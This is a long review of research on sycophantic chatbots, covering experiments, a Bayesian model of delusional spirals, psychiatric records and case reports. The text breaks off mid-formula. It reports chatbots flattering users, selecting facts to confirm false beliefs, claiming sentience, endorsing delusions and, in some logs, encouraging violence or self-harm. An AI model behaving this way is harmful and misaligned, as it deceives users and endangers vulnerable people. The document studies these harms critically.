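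Meng's objection is a fair criticism of the 49-point gap, which might well be smaller if chatbots were compared with friends. It matters little for the experiments, whose results depended on the reply that participants read. Meng also warned that cutting sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic. The tone experiment offers some hope, since tone and verdict proved separable and a chatbot could in principle disagree kindly. But the critical chatbot in the live chat was already polite and empathic, and people still liked it less.

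All the participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and their average age was 38. Norms about when to apologise, and to whom, differ between cultures, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The three experiments mostly measured intentions that people reported minutes after a single exchange, and none followed a real quarrel to see whether anyone apologised.

### Extreme opinions and false confidence

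Flattery might also affect what people believe about the world. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

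The researchers also separated the effects of facts and praise, and found that a one-sided selection of facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. This fits the finding that tone made no difference in quarrels. A company could therefore remove the compliments and leave most of the harm in place. But these chatbots had been set up to agree or disagree, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same research.

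The experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* included an unmodified chatbot. Its 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them three new numbers. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

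Suppose that someone with this guess sees 8-10-12. The new example fits the guess, but it fits the true rule as well. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a rational person's beliefs:

new odds = old odds × P(example if the guess is right) / P(example if the true rule is right)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the numbers in every example would go up by two if the guess were right, but only one in ten examples would do so under the true rule. Each such example then multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong guess by 10, and two multiply them by 100. This reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, because nine out of ten random examples would refute the guess. But if the chatbot picks examples to match the guess, they carry no information about whether it is correct. The person becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth, even if they are not biased or vain.

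When the new numbers came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. With a version that had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically, but none about which numbers to show, 11.8% found the rule. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a conflict in a marriage, but unlike studies of quarrels, this experiment had a known answer, so the extra confidence was clearly a mistake.

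### Decisions with something at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann found much more reassuring results. About 1,500 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they chatted for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or an extra-sycophantic one, or had no chat.

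The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the way the person was already leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned towards generosity and people who leaned towards keeping the money closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the two sides would move apart, as they should have if people took the chatbot's considerations at face value. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought the two sides together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them further apart than they would have been with no chat.

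Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that chatbots mix flattery with useful information, and that users have learned to discount the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. People also answered questions with a correct solution more accurately.

This is strong evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice generally makes people's decisions more extreme. It applies less well to quarrels. A chatbot can explain tax brackets to a user who doesn't understand them, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. Convergence was indeed greater when the chatbot stated more objective facts. But convergence was no weaker in decisions with a moral side, such as sharing the $3, so decisions about money and quarrels may differ less than they seem to.

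Participants in the study also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 55% chose the flattering one over neutral and challenging versions, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. People probably like a fair amount of affirmation but grow suspicious of more.

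### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation is a poor guide to the effects of consulting a chatbot every few days. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Anat Perry, who wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026) to accompany the *Science* study, argued in the same Scientific American article that people learn to get along with others through awkward disagreements with them.

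To test repeated use, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most harm in those cases.

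By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. This difference was small (*d* = 0.20), and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. Time spent with other people and intellectual humility didn't change. Users also didn't come to think themselves better than the average person, whereas Rathje's team found that they did after short conversations.

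The drop in satisfaction seems to come from users comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot the difference was only 0.13, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made them expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26). If they act on that feeling, they won't discuss the quarrel with a friend who might have told them they were wrong.

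## How agreement can turn a suspicion into a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with great conviction despite clear evidence against it. In the live chats about real quarrels, flattery shifted people's views by about one point out of seven, but some chatbot users have ended up much further from reality. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. People often call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Researchers also use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user grows more confident in a false belief as the chatbot affirms it.

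Kartik Chandra and three colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington built a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot's agreement could cause a delusional spiral even in a user who reasons perfectly. They published it in February 2026 as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

### A model of one conversation

The simulated user wants to know whether a claim, H, is true. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. H = 1 is always the truth, but the user starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

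1. The user states an opinion, which the model picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts about the question.
3. It replies with one piece of information.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot's replies are either impartial or sycophantic. In an impartial reply, the chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it says whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra's team counts a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood. That level of confidence represents the point at which someone might act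 on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

Each fact is weak evidence. It has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. For a user who trusts the chatbot, a reply suggesting that vaccines are dangerous therefore changes the odds of danger as follows:

new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

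A reply suggesting safety divides the odds of danger by 1.5. If the odds start even, they reach about 86 to 1, or 98.9% confidence, when replies suggesting danger outnumber those suggesting safety by 11. When the difference is 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, which is over 99%.

This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because 60% of its replies point towards the truth. The paper's parameters imply that the misleading replies would at some point outnumber the others by 12 in only (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, of conversations.

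Chandra's team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood. Such replies contained no information about vaccines, so users became certain of one answer or the other, depending largely on which opinions they happened to voice early.

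The researchers also tested a chatbot that made things up as often as the sycophantic one, but at random. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every sycophancy rate above zero. Unlike sycophantic inventions, random ones sometimes contradict the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also proves that when a chatbot picks examples to match each user's guess, the average belief across many rational users stays the same, even though each user becomes more certain.

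### How true statements can mislead

An obvious remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. Chandra's team modelled this with a chatbot that could report only true facts. When sycophantic, it could choose which of two facts to report, like a real chatbot that cites genuine sources but picks the ones the user will like.

Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot can choose which of two facts to tell her. Each fact has a 0.6 probability of pointing to safety, so the probability that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot can support her false view without saying anything untrue. An impartial chatbot would support it in 40% of rounds.

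Selection works in the other direction too. When the user says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot can back her up in 84% of rounds, and it reports a fact pointing to danger in only 16%. If *p* is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the share of replies supporting that view is

0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*)

When she thinks danger and safety are equally likely, this is 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. But it rises with her suspicion and passes 50% when she is about 71% confident. From then on, she hears more evidence for the falsehood than for the truth. Bad luck can take her past that point, since three more replies for danger than for safety put her at 77%. This helps explain why, as The Decoder reports, some simulated users quickly learned the truth while others moved steadily away from it.

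By the same arithmetic, about 15% of users would eventually become more than 99% confident in the falsehood if a truthful chatbot flattered them in every round. That is fewer than the half who became that confident when the chatbot could invent facts, but about 20 times as many as with an impartial chatbot.

Accuracy helps more when sycophancy is low. At sycophancy rates below about 42%, a truthful chatbot gives even a fully convinced user more evidence for the truth than against it, so she should eventually recover. For a chatbot that can make things up, this is true only below about 17%. In the simulations, the truthful chatbot still caused significantly more spirals than the impartial one at a sycophancy rate of 10%, but these counts include users who passed 99% confidence in the false belief and later changed their minds. The 42% and 17% figures, like all the percentages in the previous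 two paragraphs, are calculations from the paper's parameters, not results that the researchers reported.

Some evidence suggests that selection misleads real people as well. In the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis*, one chatbot was told to show examples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule. The examples were valid, yet only 8.4% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 among participants who saw the fitted examples and fell by 57 in the random group.

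In the model, a chatbot that always reported both facts could not flatter anyone, because it would have no choice about which facts to include. Real chatbots can't report every fact about vaccines, so they have to select some, and checking each sentence for accuracy won't show whether they selected fairly.

### Why warnings only partly work

The second remedy is to warn people. The "informed" user in the model knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often it is. At first she treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot.

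Warnings greatly reduced the risk of spirals but did not eliminate it. According to PPC Land, the scale for spirals in the paper's charts goes up to 60% for trusting users but only 1.5% for informed ones. The remaining risk was greatest when the chatbot was only moderately sycophantic.

An informed user can detect a flattering chatbot by noticing that it agrees with her too often. If she voices both opinions equally often, an impartial chatbot will agree with her about half the time. A chatbot that flatters her in every round, making up support when necessary, will agree every time, so after 20 rounds she can be almost certain that something is wrong. But if it flatters her in only 10% of rounds, she can expect about 11 agreements in 20 rounds instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. She also has good reason to keep listening, because the chatbot's other replies are informative.

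Warnings can also keep a user from learning that vaccines are safe. If she realises that the chatbot is highly sycophantic, she ignores most of what it tells her, so she avoids the delusion but stays close to 50% sure.

| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can make things up | Trusting | Above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1; 50% at π = 1 |
| True facts only | Trusting | Fewer, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 |
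| Can make things up | Informed | Far fewer; above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from about 0.6 |
| True facts only | Informed | Far fewer than for trusting users; above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

Surprisingly, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more effectively than the one that could make things up. Chandra's team suspects that selective truth is harder to detect, and the parameters support this. When a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a truthful chatbot that always flatters will agree only about 74% of the time, because it sometimes has no suitable fact. A chatbot that invents its support would agree as often if it flattered in about half its replies, so a truthful chatbot that always flatters can look like one that flatters moderately.

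The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title could mislead, because the trusting user calculates perfectly but starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. If a user starts at even odds and has a correct model of how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that she can pass 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The large effects in the paper therefore come from misplaced trust, though informed users are also affected slightly.

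Real users may fall somewhere between the model's two kinds of user. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to discount flattery without being warned about it, but Torres recognised that his chatbot was flattering him and continued to spiral. The model's informed user always acts on her suspicion, which a frightened or elated person may not be able to do.

### The psychiatric account

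Psychiatrists have proposed a broader explanation in which the chatbot changes along with the user. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares these conversations to a rare psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of the authors treat patients in Britain and have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

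Most people give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and tend to reason towards conclusions they find comforting. People with psychosis are also prone to "jumping to conclusions", or forming confident beliefs on very little evidence. In Chandra's model, such a person might multiply the odds by 3 after each supporting reply instead of 1.5, and would then pass 99% confidence after five net supporting replies instead of 12.

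The chatbot then adapts to the user. It predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so if the earlier messages read like a story about a conspiracy, it is more likely to continue the story. In Chandra's model, however, the sycophancy rate is fixed. Paul Gallacher extended that model so that the rate responds to the user's satisfaction, and found that this makes spirals develop faster.

Isolation leaves a user without other people to question a suspicion. A friend might point out that colleagues who went to lunch without you probably just forgot to ask. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so miss conversations like this. A user who believes that friends can't be trusted also has a reason to avoid them. Dohnány and colleagues think that attachment to a chatbot adds to the problem, because people are less sceptical of a companion they trust.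 They acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited, and cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted its influence better than seeing it as conscious.

The team tested the idea with a simulation, described in a preprint (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose teammates had not invited them to lunch, with varying levels of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, with one of six personalities ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, the paranoia in each side's messages predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, after allowing for each side's own previous level. The coefficients were 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot.

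This shows that two language models can draw each other into paranoia, at least when some models are instructed to encourage it. It is weak evidence about people, since a language model playing a worried worker may be far more suggestible than a real worker. The authors describe much of their proposal as speculative.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with classic *folie à deux*, in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them who has no such illness. A chatbot has no psychotic illness, and in many accounts the user introduces the idea. *Folie à deux* is also a contested diagnosis, and the latest psychiatric manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder. These are good reasons to treat the name as a metaphor, but they don't rule out the feedback loop.

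A model by three Indian researchers, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), gives the loop a mathematical form. It combines how strongly the chatbot echoes the user with how much the user enjoys flattery, in a single number *a*. Let *L* be the logarithm of the odds that the user assigns to the false belief. For a user with no initial leaning, and leaving out random influences, the model reduces to

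rate of change of *L* = *aL* − sinh(*L*)

The second term represents the user's scepticism. When *L* is small, sinh(*L*) is almost equal to *L*, so a slight suspicion fades if *a* is below 1 and grows if *a* is above 1. It stops growing when the second term becomes as large as the first, which happens at about 83% confidence when *a* is 1.5. Above the tipping point of *a* = 1, the belief sustains itself, and a small amount of contrary evidence does not dislodge it. The numbers have no clinical meaning, because nobody has measured *a* in a patient.

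Chat logs offer a more direct test. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from 19 people who had experienced delusions. It found that the person and the chatbot influenced each other, but the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. A chatbot that agrees once may therefore keep a delusion going by staying consistent with itself, an effect that neither flattery nor a fixed rate of sycophancy accounts for.

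### Friends, sleep and prior illness

Chandra's simulated user learns about vaccines from one source only. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, the team behind the echo-trap model, add other people by placing each user in a social network. A person's belief now also moves towards the beliefs of their contacts:

social influence = *J* × (sum of the differences between each contact's belief and one's own)

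Here *J* is the strength of the pull to conform. In the simulations, this pull did not help when everyone was starting to believe the same falsehood, but a few well-connected "teachers" who gradually learned the truth could bring the whole network back to it. The model makes this easy for the teachers, because they influence everyone else and nobody influences them. If the formula is applied to a real user who has no contacts, there are no differences to add up, so the social influence is zero.

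Chandra's user also has no stake in the answer. Someone who believes they have made a great discovery wants it to be true, and may dismiss replies that count against it. This would make real people more vulnerable than the model suggests. Other simplifications make the model overstate the risk. Few people start at even odds on whether the universe is false, and a user who is 99% sure that a claim is wrong needs 23 net supporting replies to become 99% sure that it is right, rather than the 12 needed from even odds. The model also treats every reply as new evidence, but a rational person wouldn't count the same argument again each time it was repeated.

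The largest omission is the user's health. Psychiatrists often explain psychosis with the stress-vulnerability model, in which illness develops when stress exceeds what a predisposed person can cope with. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) apply this model to chatbots and treat long, emotionally charged conversations as a new source of stress, alongside sleep loss and isolation. A user who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning can be exposed to all three.

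Many psychological theories also start at an earlier point than Chandra's model. According to *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, people often form delusions while trying to explain strange or unpleasant experiences, which stress or poor sleep can trigger. Someone who has not slept for three nights may feel that strangers are watching them and ask a chatbot why. If the chatbot agrees that they are being watched, it could help turn the feeling into a settled belief, but it would not have caused the feeling.

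Reported cases often include such risk factors. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists isolation, insomnia, unstable mood and earlier signs of psychosis, and notes that some patients were taking stimulants or drugs that act on dopamine. Torres increased his use of ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, but he did so on the chatbot's advice. The drug may therefore have been part of how the chatbot harmed him rather than a separate explanation.

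### From the model to real cases

Chandra's model shows that a chatbot's agreement can be enough to cause a delusional spiral, even when the user is not ill, foolish or vain and the chatbot says nothing false. Rational people can therefore be at risk, and better fact-checking will not necessarily solve the problem.

The percentages depend on parameters that the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter threshold or a user with more initial confidence in the truth would lower the rates. Their estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time comes from tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, which did not measure π as the model defines it. A 50% rate of spirals among simulated users therefore does not indicate how many ChatGPT users will develop delusions. The comparisons between remedies are more reliable, because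 the relative patterns held when the researchers changed these assumptions.

We also cannot use the model to establish what happened to a particular person. People have long built delusions around radio and television, which supplied the content without necessarily causing the illness. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, argue that chatbots differ because they can help construct a delusion by mirroring the user's language, producing personalised material and validating it. This is plausible, but someone in the early stages of psychosis may also seek out a chatbot because they are becoming ill, so the same transcript could record either a cause or a symptom. The most direct test would be to assign vulnerable people to either a flattering or an impartial chatbot and see who became deluded, but this would be unethical.

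## Clinical records and chat logs of delusion, mania and suicidal crisis

Psychiatrists disagree about how often they see patients whose delusions involve a chatbot. John Torous of Harvard Medical School read about AI psychosis in the news and expected a wave of patients that never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). But clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with delusions involving AI, and searched the hospital's records to count them. A Danish team had already done a similar search.

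### Two searches of patients' records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. To look for cases, he and his colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen searched more than ten million notes, dated September 2022 to June 2025, on 53,974 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

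The researchers found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them read the notes independently, settled their disagreements, and concluded that 38 patients might have been harmed by using a chatbot. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Fewer than five patients had mania or a related state. Some patients with obsessions used a chatbot compulsively for relief. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness, talk through problems or ease loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

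*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the Vanderbilt review, covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After discarding irrelevant matches by hand, they divided the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

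| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode | Earlier psychiatric hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) | 16 (57%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) | 22 (79%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) | 14 (82%) |

The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. They called it an "amplifier" in 18, because it had worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It was the object of the delusion in six cases, and a "catalyst" in only three, setting off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The raters put no cases in a further category, "coauthor", for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. That may be because a clinician's note rarely contains enough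 of a conversation to show who added what.

The review found a high share of first episodes. Julia Sheffield, who co-wrote it, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). The share may also be high because clinicians ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic, or because first episodes tend to occur in young adults, who use chatbots most. A first psychotic episode was rarely a patient's first psychiatric illness, since 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

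Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues link this to the model's known sycophancy, though they say their study design can't establish a cause. The link is weak, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbots were gaining users throughout.

### Why these counts are not a prevalence

The Danish records can't show the prevalence of harm from chatbots, because nobody examined the patients for it and clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Only 0.23% of the patients had any note that mentioned one, even harmlessly. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that surveys of the general public and of chatbot users put use for mental health alone at roughly 25% to 50%, and that estimates for patients are largely absent. Even if the Danish patients used chatbots much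 less than that, their notes must have missed most of the use and an unknown amount of harm.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and there are very probably more. But clinicians are more likely to write down alarming chatbot use than ordinary use, so 38 patients out of 126 doesn't mean that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them. A note that is compatible with harm also doesn't prove that harm occurred.

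Bergson and colleagues call their figure of 0.013% (28 of 215,712) a prevalence estimate, though they list biased detection among its limitations. Another problem is that only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the 215,712 include everyone who received mental health care. If, hypothetically, 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients who could have qualified, 20 times the reported figure.

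OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week. The team also writes that its own figure "converges" with this estimate, but OpenAI's is five times as high. Because the Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, even a perfect match would have been a coincidence.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an estimated 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The share showing heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15%. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people for 0.07% and 1.2 million for 0.15%. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a lower figure for psychosis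 or mania, 490,000, only because it assumes 700 million users.

OpenAI's analysis covers far more people than any hospital review, but automated searches for rare events produce many false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, or 0.05%, false alarms would account for most of the 0.07%. When Moore and colleagues checked by hand the user messages that their own software had flagged as violent, only 82 of 133 were. The software did better on suicidal thoughts, where 69 of 81 flags were correct. Automated searches can also miss people in crisis, because they don't always say so plainly.

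The estimates are more useful as a measure of how often ChatGPT replies to someone in crisis than of how much harm it causes. Among 800 million people, some are psychotic or suicidal in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and even a perfect count would include those who write to ChatGPT about it. If only 1% of ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis were dangerous, those replies could still reach thousands of people a week.

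### A patient and her chat logs

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had their patient's chat logs as well as her medical history when they wrote *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first case reports on the subject in a psychiatric journal.

Ms. A was 26, worked in medicine and understood well how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took a stimulant, but had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Some of her first questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

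The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it produced a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions disappeared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

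Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little because of air travel and again believed that she was in contact with her brother, though this time the chatbot had given her little encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse is evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. Sleep loss and a stimulant preceded both episodes, while the chatbot's flattery preceded only the first. They also argue that GPT-4o helped the first delusion form and wasn't merely its passive object. Both points can be true, because lack of sleep may have made her psychotic both times while the chatbot supplied much of the first delusion's content and perhaps sped it up. A delusion may also return without the help it needed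 to form, so the second episode doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first.

In other cases the illness clearly came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot later, while his medication was having little effect. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) report on a man in his thirties whose psychosis they attribute to substance use. The chatbot still appeared to reinforce his delusions, and it contradicted medical advice. A chatbot can therefore interfere with the treatment of an illness even if it played no part in starting it.

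A long chat log can also distract from other causes. In Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), the parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of messages from the three months before she went to hospital, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived with a mild fever, a fast heartbeat, total insomnia and confusion that came and went. These can be signs of physical illness, and her doctors ordered extensive tests.

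### What 19 people's conversations contain

Moore and colleagues collected 4,761 chats from 19 participants, far more conversation than any case report contains. Many of the participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others had appeared in news stories. Of the messages whose model was recorded, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

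The team drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient" and "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them to each message, with the three previous messages as context. To check the results, three people rated each of 560 messages, half chosen at random and half from those the model had flagged. The model matched their majority view 78% of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms, and the majority disagreed with it on 116 of the 299 test messages to which it applied a code.

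By this method, chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. The figure is an average across participants, so the heaviest user, with 121,415 messages, doesn't dominate it. But the definition of sycophancy was broad. It included positive affirmation (coded in 65% of chatbot messages) and summarising what the user had said (36%), both of which therapists also do. Attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, as when a chatbot said an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP", is much closer to what most people mean by flattery. The model flagged this in 37.5% of messages, but human raters agreed with it on only 4 of the 13 test messages it had flagged.

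The team also defined delusion broadly when it reported signs of it in more than 45% of all messages. The count included mystical talk about consciousness and messages that treated the chatbot as a person. A narrower category, apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, applied to 15.5% of users' messages and about 29% of the chatbots', so the chatbots endorsed delusions roughly twice as often as users did.

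The best-supported finding is that chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. Human raters agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 test messages it had flagged for this. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. After a chatbot made such a claim, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average than after other messages. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the claims.

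Moore and colleagues also looked at how chatbots replied when users expressed thoughts of suicide or of violence against others. Two researchers had read every user message flagged as expressing either.

| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | To violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for suicidal thoughts, includes referral to help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
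| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

According to one sentence in the paper, chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but the paper's chart and the team's later summary both give 33.3%. The 17% is probably the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence, put in that sentence by mistake.

Both percentages may largely reflect a few long relationships with a chatbot, because only two participants sent five or more violent messages and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but not all the chatbot replies. In the test sample, human raters agreed with only 3 of the software's 10 flags for encouraging violence and 3 of its 10 for encouraging self-harm. The software may be more accurate when the user has just expressed such thoughts, but the true rates could be well below those in the table.

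Some of the failures certainly happened. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

### How chatbots answer signs of psychosis

Scripted messages can help show whether the failures in the logs are peculiar to those 19 people, although they can't show what happens to a user. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. They sent these and a set of control messages to the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and compared the replies. All three versions often replied inappropriately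 to the psychotic messages, and did so more often when the message was grandiose or disorganised than when it expressed other delusions.

The best-known result appears in the headline of PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The 26 is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities:

odds = probability of an inappropriate reply / probability of an appropriate one

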